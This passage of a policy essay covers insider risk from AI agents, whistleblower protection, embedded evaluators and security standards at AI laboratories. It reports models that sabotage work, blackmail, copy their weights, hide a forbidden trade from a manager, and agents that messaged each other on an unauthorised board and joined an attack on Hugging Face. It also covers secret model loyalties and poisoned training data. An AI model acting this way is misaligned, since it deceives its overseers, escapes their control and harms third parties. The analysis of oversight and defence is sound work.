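Martin and Mercer start from personnel security, a discipline they call immature, and acknowledge that many of its practices rest on limited evidence. They also compare company-funded research on AI safety with tobacco companies' funding of research on smoking, and advise caution about claims that nobody has independently checked. A frontier laboratory has a conflict of interest because it builds the model, decides whether the model has passed and wants to use it.

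### Apollo Research's proposal

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose extending American insider-risk policy to AI models. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A misaligned model has goals, and therefore takes actions, that its developers or users did not intend.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that models now have the access of trusted staff and are capable of harmful acts. The Defense Department runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have tried to sabotage work, blackmail people, copy their own weights, gain access to restricted tools and mislead the people overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does these things in an adversarial test will not necessarily do them in real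 use.

Researchers have found that many existing insider-threat rules don't cover AI models. The 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction on insider threats refer to "a person", and the rules for cleared contractors refer to "personnel". An agency could therefore comply fully with its insider-threat policy without ever examining an AI agent that reads more classified documents than any of its analysts.

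The group recommends at least three measures, each based on something agencies already do with people:

- Test each model under conditions like those in which the agency will use it, and look for misuse of the access it will have there.
- Monitor it continuously, and report and block harmful actions promptly.
- Add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

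Agencies would also set out in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, as the 13 clearance guidelines do for people, and plan how to contain a model that behaves that way.

The third measure is the most valuable because it works even when the first two fail. Apollo's broader claim, that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, is overstated. A stolen file does the same damage whoever takes it, but many of the controls that restrain people have no effect on software. Apollo also suggests that models may be the greater risk because no programme covers them. Whether they are depends on how often models misuse their access, which the memorandum does not estimate. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in the first recommendation, though this does not make the recommendation wrong.

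### Employees and agents compared

Least privilege works well for AI agents, and a laboratory can apply it more strictly to them than to people. Researchers would lose time and patience if they had to request every file, but a laboratory can issue an agent a new credential for each task and revoke it when the task ends. Agents therefore need not accumulate permissions from old projects the way long-serving employees often do.

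Identity checks for employees can also be applied to AI agents, but with more work. Each employee has an account, but a laboratory may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If they all share an account, nobody can tell from the logs which copy opened a file or who asked it to. Each copy therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it.

Logging also works for agents, and in one respect works better than for employees, because an agent can act only through software that the laboratory can monitor. The ISL3 monitoring that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend already covers the accounts that programs use. But agents can act much faster than people. Linwei Ding took nearly a year to upload about 1,000 files, whereas an agent that opens ten files a second will have opened 18,000 by the time an analyst has spent half an hour on the alarm. The system therefore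 has to stop the agent before the analyst investigates.

The log should record what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, but Martin and Mercer warn against taking this as a literal account of how they reached an answer. An earlier version of their paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), adds that people's explanations of their own decisions are not always reliable either.

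Agents have one clear advantage over people: a company can erase what they learn on a task, as it cannot with what Dr Chen learned in a previous job. When an agent finishes a task for ALPINE, the company can delete its working notes and start a fresh copy for SUMMIT. Nothing from ALPINE carries over unless someone has saved the notes elsewhere or used them in training.

Background checks do not carry over to AI agents, because a model has no former employers, foreign relatives or criminal record. The laboratory knows how it trained the model in far more detail than any employer knows a person's upbringing, but it can't reliably predict the model's behaviour from that knowledge, so it has to rely on tests.

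Deterrence by punishment doesn't carry over to AI agents either. The prospect of prison or a ruined career may deter an engineer from selling secrets. A laboratory can retrain or delete a model, but it has no good reason to expect the threat of either to restrain the model. The law can still deter people who deploy an agent carelessly or use one to steal.

Foreign intelligence services also lose some of their usual ways to recruit a spy, because they can't pay an AI agent's debts, seduce it or threaten its family. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems don't take out grievances on their managers either. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, they expect sophisticated attackers to use hidden instructions and poisoned training data instead. Such an attack may be cheaper than recruiting a person, and if it works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on others.

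An employer also cannot count on an agent's loyalty. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model received an insider tip about a share and traded on it, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. On their explanation, the researchers had given the model the goal of making money, and management's disapproval did not affect how it pursued that goal. This explanation does not require that the model meant to deceive anyone. Most employees would see that it is wiser to do what management says. A company should build important rules into an agent's permissions, so that the trading system rejects a forbidden trade whatever the agent decides.

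The two-person rule carries over only in part, because it relies on two people who judge separately. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful change to the code with probability *p*, and that *ρ* measures how far two reviewers' mistakes coincide, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The chance that both approve it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each reviewer misses 5 per cent of harmful changes (*p*) and their errors are independent, two reviewers would let through two or three of every 1,000. If the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.5, they would let through about 26. Two copies of a model that make exactly the same mistakes would let through 50, as many as one copy on its own. It is not safe to assume that *ρ* is low for copies of one model, since they share the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. A second model from another developer may help,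 but the two may have learned from much of the same public text. For the most sensitive actions, at least one of the approvals should come from a person.

Copies may also influence one another if they can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) and UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* report that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent refused to take part, according to the *Brief independent investigation*. A laboratory that relies on its agents being isolated has to test that isolation.

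### Access or intent

Calling an agent an "insider" can suggest that it has motives, as Ames and Montes had. Martin and Mercer's phrase "betrays trust" encourages this reading, but they also say that apparent deceit may be only a model's response to an ambiguous instruction. In one study they cite, models dealing blackjack departed from fair play when the instructions only implied that the cards should be random, but mostly played fairly when they had an explicit choice.

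Pistillo and colleagues reply that official definitions of insider risk do not require intent. The American policy of 2012 covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes an employee sending a secret file to the wrong address. Britain has also dropped intent from its definition. Until 2023, the government's adviser on personnel security, now called the National Protective Security Authority, defined an insider as a person who exploits their access for unauthorised purposes or intends to. It now includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer note that this makes everyone an insider, and that the authority calls the few who are dangerous "insider threats".

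The definition based on access is more useful for deciding on controls. If an agent deletes a research database, the damage is the same whether the cause was a bad instruction, a hidden instruction or a goal the model acquired in training, and a limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented the deletion in all three cases. But taken literally, the definition also covers a program that makes nightly backups. An agent needs closer attention than such a program because it chooses its own steps towards a goal, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do with its access.

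Intent is harder to ignore when investigating an incident, because official guidance defines a "leak" as a deliberate disclosure to the media and a "spill" as an accidental disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues say that whistleblowing or blackmail by a model could count as a leak. An investigator who has to choose between the two terms may spend time on whether the agent meant to disclose the information, when it is more urgent to find out whether the cause was the agent's instructions, something it read or the model itself. A fault in the model would be present in every copy the company is running, so the company could not solve the problem by removing one agent, as it could by dismissing one disloyal engineer.

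## Whistleblowers and outside oversight in a closed laboratory

An engineer who sends confidential documents out of a laboratory may be selling them to a rival or warning someone about a danger. Intelligence agencies also have difficulty telling the two apart, and American law gives their staff official channels for complaints about secret work. An AI laboratory can adopt an agency's secrecy without adopting any such channels.

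### Oversight of government secrets

American intelligence agencies worked for decades with little supervision from Congress. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to kill foreign leaders, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. Each chamber then set up a permanent intelligence committee, and the president must keep both committees informed. The defence secretary may leave the most sensitive special access programmes out of the normal reports to Congress, but must still tell the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee about them.

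Large agencies also have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, can demand the agency's files, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Suppose that the officer who wrote the report on the foreign missile learns that her agency has misled Congress about how it intercepts calls. She could go to prison for giving a newspaper the details. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 offers another route:

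1. She takes her complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible.
2. If it is, the inspector general passes it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general rejects it, she may go to the committees herself, provided that she says so first and follows instructions for protecting the secrets.

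The act did not forbid reprisals. Obama did so by directive in 2012, and Congress followed with a statute in 2014.

These arrangements have sometimes failed badly. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme and spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped all ten felony charges the next year in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified publicly to the Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept them from saying so, and the public found out from Snowden. Clapper later called his answer a mistake.

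Executives can also obstruct overseers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency staff had improperly searched computers that Senate investigators were using to examine the CIA's interrogation programme. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the intelligence community's inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Trump dismissed that inspector general in 2020, and about 17 others in January 2025. Still, the obstruction in the CIA and Ukraine cases came to light partly because an inspector general had a legal right to investigate.

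### What a laboratory has instead

A laboratory has a board, lawyers and perhaps a safety committee, and all of them depend on executives for information. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until November 2023, said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI's new chair replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the board's brief removal of Altman and concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted it.

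Regulators and prosecutors can demand a company's documents, but usually only once they suspect it has broken the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No official has a standing right to enter a laboratory's compartments and look for such incidents before they do harm.

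Employees are the most likely source of a warning, but OpenAI once gave its staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing staff for a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

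OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. But Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company similar powers.

The withdrawal left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. A laboratory needs these to stop a former employee from giving its training methods to a competitor, but they can also cover evidence of danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that whistleblower law did not help, because it protects people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them involved none.

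### The Aschenbrenner case

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company. After an outsider hacked OpenAI that year, he shared the memo with some board members, according to NDTV. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

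Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said that managers were angry that he had gone to the board, that HR gave him a formal warning, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

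OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disagreed with his description of its security. It has not published the document or the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leak was the real reason or a pretext. Either way, OpenAI used its rules on confidential information to dismiss someone who had asked for stricter security.

### How one control catches both

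A few months before Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity, as Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported. Monitoring tools can show an investigator which files someone opened and where they went, but the same record can fit a thief or a critic:

| What the record shows | If the employee is a thief | If the employee has a safety concern | What might separate them |
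|---|---|---|---|
| Opens another team's files | Looks for something to sell | Checks whether the team skipped a test | Whether the files bear on a complaint |
| Copies documents before resigning | Takes them to a new employer | Keeps evidence in case the company deletes it | Content, such as training code or test results |
| Writes to an outside organisation | Delivers secrets | Asks a regulator or evaluator for help | The recipient |
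| Switches to a private phone | Hides the sale | Fears retaliation | Very little |

The last row gets worse as monitoring gets stricter, because critics who fear it start to behave more like spies.

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information in work that included contact with an outside evaluator. Korbak said that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. The three said in their open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety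 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied being the source of a press story about the security of OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement. The company did not say what the breach was. It may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, but the remaining staff cannot tell which contacts with an evaluator would get them dismissed.

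Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at ISL2, the level that also introduces need-to-know. There is a good case for introducing the two together, because need-to-know stops colleagues from casually checking each other, and someone who looks for evidence of a problem may break a rule by doing so. The protection also helps security. Jack Teixeira's colleagues held back what they knew partly because they expected an overreaction, and an employee with a trusted place to report a weakness has less reason to tell a journalist.

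Whistleblower protection works only if complaints go to someone outside the security team, such as an independent director or an outside lawyer, and security staff cannot read them. A thief could file a complaint to protect himself, so filing one should not give anyone immunity. Instead, the company could be required to have an independent person review the evidence before it dismisses an employee who has filed a complaint.

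### What the law protects

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
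| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended by the AI Act | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a manager | Bill before Congress |

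SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act does not protect an engineer who discovers such a danger but whose job falls outside its coverage, though California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports lawbreaking. The act also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

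The act's list of recipients doesn't include the press or evaluators such as METR, so the act would probably not have protected Korbak's messages. A separate federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

The European rules allow people to go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. They also require the employer to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. A researcher in San Francisco may send a complaint to Brussels, but European law probably could not protect her from dismissal.

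The federal bill would help people in Aschenbrenner's position more directly, because it covers lapses that could let foreign entities obtain AI technology. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for securities fraud.

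Even under a good law, it is hard for an employee to prove that she was dismissed for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier to prove for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a complaint probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

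Classifying a laboratory's work would remove some of this protection. An engineer is not allowed to give classified information to California's attorney general, and the European directive does not override national rules on classified material. If the government classified part of a laboratory's research, it would need to open its own complaint channels to the people who do that work.

### Safety staff who see only part

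Compartments can keep safety staff from learning about dangers they would otherwise report, as at Oak Ridge, where workers did not know their material could start a chain reaction. Suppose ALPINE's new recipe makes a model much better at finding software flaws, while SUMMIT is giving the same model a tool that runs code on the internet. A reviewer who knows about only one of these projects may reasonably approve it, but together they could produce a model that breaks into other companies' systems.

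If a company has *n* compartments and a reviewer may enter *k* of them, the share of pairs that the reviewer can examine together is:

*k*(*k* − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Ten compartments form 45 pairs. A reviewer with access to three compartments can examine three of those pairs, or about 7 per cent. A reviewer with access to half the compartments can examine only 22 per cent.

The company could give a small safety team access to every compartment, but this would weaken security. Its members would be attractive targets, like administrators with the same access. Under the earlier assumptions, a team of five would add about 0.5 to 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing everything. The company can reduce the damage by having them read documents inside each compartment without taking copies, and it should vet them as strictly as anyone who can copy the weights.

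### Secrets kept by the leadership

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people seize power, including the leaders of an AI company. A coup has usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse to take part or expose the plot. AI systems that do their work would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about secret loyalties. A small group could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and have it pass that loyalty on to the models it helps build. The group could then wait to act until governments and armies depend on those models.

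Compartments would make an improper project easier to hide, because fewer people would see the training data or know what the largest training runs were for. The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance of a warning. If each person who knows about the project has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, a project known to 500 people is almost certain to be reported. The chance falls to 64 per cent if 50 people know and to 18 per cent if ten know. Ten people could be enough to run such a project if AI agents did the work of researchers.

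Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that a loyalty of this kind would survive years of retraining and outside use in a model. They add that a company's leaders would still face courts, armies and the suppliers of their chips and electricity. Hidden behaviour did survive safety training in Anthropic's insecure-code experiment, which weakens the first point a little, but that behaviour was far simpler than a lasting political loyalty.

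A stronger reply from defenders of strict security is that weak controls make it easier for a foreign state or a single employee to plant a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend strong information security, along with audits for hidden loyalties. The two-person rule and unalterable logs can restrain a chief executive as well as an engineer, but only if the chief executive cannot waive them. The danger comes mostly from compartments that only the leadership can open. Requiring that someone independent be able to enter each one would address this with little loss of secrecy.

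### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

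The first disputes were over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and as late as 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But to judge a model's risk, an evaluator needs some of the information that a laboratory considers secret. Anthropic later said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

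The companies have reason to be cautious, because each evaluator with access is another place attackers could steal from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. In October and November, METR published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

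OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it; also the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the monitoring study has only preliminary agreement |
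| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's arrangement with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may not publish anything based on what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

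These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter anyone with a complaint about management. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and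 the choice of assessors, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

Earlier work suggests that even limited access is useful. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more trouble getting access. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An inspector general has less reason to worry about this, because an agency cannot decline the next inspection.

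Congress could give evaluators a firmer position. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to undergo review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Act would also replace state laws on frontier safety with federal ones. The bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.

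### Publishing the rules

The United States publishes the executive order that sets what officials may classify, who may classify it and when the secrecy ends, but keeps the classified information itself secret. A laboratory could likewise publish three things without helping a thief much: its rules for creating compartments, how many people outside management can enter every compartment, and a ban on training models to serve particular individuals.

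SB 53 already works partly this way. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets them redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. If a company included its compartmentalisation rules in that framework, breaking them would breach the act, and a safety researcher who discovered a forbidden project could legally report it to the attorney general.

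## What only governments can supply

A laboratory can set up compartments, monitor its own systems and admit evaluators without anyone's permission. Other protections that agencies rely on require powers or information that only a state has:

| Protection | What a company can do alone | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Search public records, interview applicants and call referees | Intelligence files, and authority to decide who may see state secrets |
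| Threat intelligence | Study attacks on its own network and buy reports from security firms | What spies and intercepted messages reveal about an attacker's plans |
| Counter-intelligence investigation | Search its own premises, devices and logs | Power to tap a suspect's phone or demand their bank records |
| Accredited secure facilities | Build a shielded room to the published specification | Government approval to keep classified material in it |
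| Criminal penalties | Dismiss or sue someone, or report them to the FBI | Power to prosecute, and secrecy offences that cover its own research |

Threat intelligence may be the most serious day-to-day gap. Suppose a researcher gets a flattering message from a recruiter abroad. An intelligence agency may know from an intercepted call that the recruiter works for a foreign service, but the laboratory has no way to find out. The agency can't explain how it knows without endangering its source, so it can give the full warning only to someone with a clearance. A laboratory would therefore benefit from two or three cleared people on its security team, even if none of its researchers had a clearance.

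American companies and agencies already exchange technical details of cyberattacks under a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It covers signs of hacking, so it offers little help to a company trying to find out whether an employee works for a foreign government.

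People who steal a company's secrets can get up to ten years in prison, or 15 if they meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove that the material was a trade secret and what the thief intended, which is where the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed. By contrast, someone who takes classified papers home without authority can go to prison even if they never planned to show anyone.

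### The industrial security programme

The American government has long relied on private companies to build its secret weapons and satellites. The National Industrial Security Program sets the terms on which these companies may hold classified information. In December 2020 the Department of Defense turned the programme's manual, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), into a binding regulation, 32 CFR Part 117.

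A laboratory that wins a missile-defence contract needs a sponsor and a facility clearance before it can start work. *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the company to be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. The company must also fill three posts with cleared people: a senior manager responsible for the whole operation, a facility security officer and a head of the insider-threat programme. One person may hold more than one of these posts, but all holders must normally be American citizens.

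Other executives and major shareholders may also need clearances. If the government agrees, the board can instead pass a resolution that formally excludes them from classified information. A foreign chief scientist could therefore keep her job while the company did classified work, as long as she took no part in that work and could not influence how the company performed the contract.

Foreign investors are a more common complication, since Gulf sovereign funds have put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An applicant must disclose any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more. A small stake with no say in management may require only a board resolution acknowledging it. If a foreign company owns the applicant outright, the government may require the owner to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens, who then run the business largely without the owner's involvement.

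Once the laboratory is cleared, its insider-threat programme must "gather, integrate, and report" signs of a threat, in line with Obama's 2011 order. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* also requires the laboratory to inspect itself at least once a year and its senior manager to certify the result. Government inspectors visit repeatedly, sometimes unannounced, and investigators can interview employees in private and ask for personnel files. No outsider has comparable powers over a laboratory's commercial research.

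The programme leaves that research out for two reasons. Its duties apply only to classified information, and a training recipe that a laboratory discovered with its own money normally falls outside Obama's classification order. A company also can't join just to protect its own secrets, because it must need access to classified information for a government purpose.

As a result, a laboratory might have cleared engineers adapting a model for missile defence while uncleared colleagues in the same building train its successor. A foreign intelligence service might well prefer to steal the successor, but the inspectors have no authority over how the company protects it.

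Congress could extend secrecy to private research, as it has done once before. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication printed similar information.

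A similar law for AI would affect far more people. Few civilians need to know how to design a bomb, whereas companies and universities in many countries use the same training methods for search engines, medical software and chatbots.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart's task force is trying to take private security as far as it can go. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers, and current and former officials. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate that protection within six months of choosing to. It released the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. The acknowledgements include security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic, though being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

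The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort but leaves each organisation to decide who qualifies. SL5 fills that blank with its custodians of model weights. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

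The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Unlike an access list, which a laboratory can change in an afternoon, a chip's security features must be included before the manufacturer finalises the design. The standard calls for chips that can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. It notes that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial suppliers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

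*SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts research, training and internal model use on a network with no outside connections. The network can link a San Francisco office to distant data centres, with each link encrypted twice on equipment from different suppliers. This partly answers Thiergart's worry that engineers would refuse to move to the desert. The weights sit in "enclaves" within the network, each confined to a single building. Enclaves accept only tested, cryptographically signed code, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. Models that conduct their own experiments do so in confined environments outside the enclaves.

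The buildings follow the applicable rules for SCIFs, the government's secure rooms. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Cabinets that hold the most sensitive machines must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

Limits on data leaving an enclave could severely disrupt training runs spread over several buildings. Computers that train one model together exchange updates constantly, so they would soon exceed the limit, and staff would have to carry the excess on encrypted drives. The task force suggests, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training could work with one such exchange a day, but it accepts that training across several sites might become impossible.

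The draft lists three main questions that it leaves open:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need government help?
- Can anyone reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data and other inputs?
- Can encrypted links between distant buildings withstand a leading state?

The standard's adaptation of the rules for SCIFs has another weakness. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the building, and that person may be under pressure to open it in time for a training run. An outside inspector could solve this problem without requiring the company to do classified work.

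### How much the state should do

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national programme to fill the gaps. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't.

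Over two to three years, the White House would coordinate several agencies:

- Federal cybersecurity and vetting agencies would design a screening process for AI staff.
- Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI companies and speed up clearances for key staff who need to receive it.
- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws and employees' credentials to find weaknesses.
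- The Defense Department or the Energy Department would lead the building of highly secure data centres, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies.

The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes starting with small prototypes that can run a finished model but not train one from scratch. They could serve as emergency shelters for a model found to be dangerous only after training. This is the most practical part of the plan, because a small site could open sooner and would be useful even if nobody built the larger ones. It would do much less to protect research insights, which would remain in the laboratories' offices and their researchers' heads.

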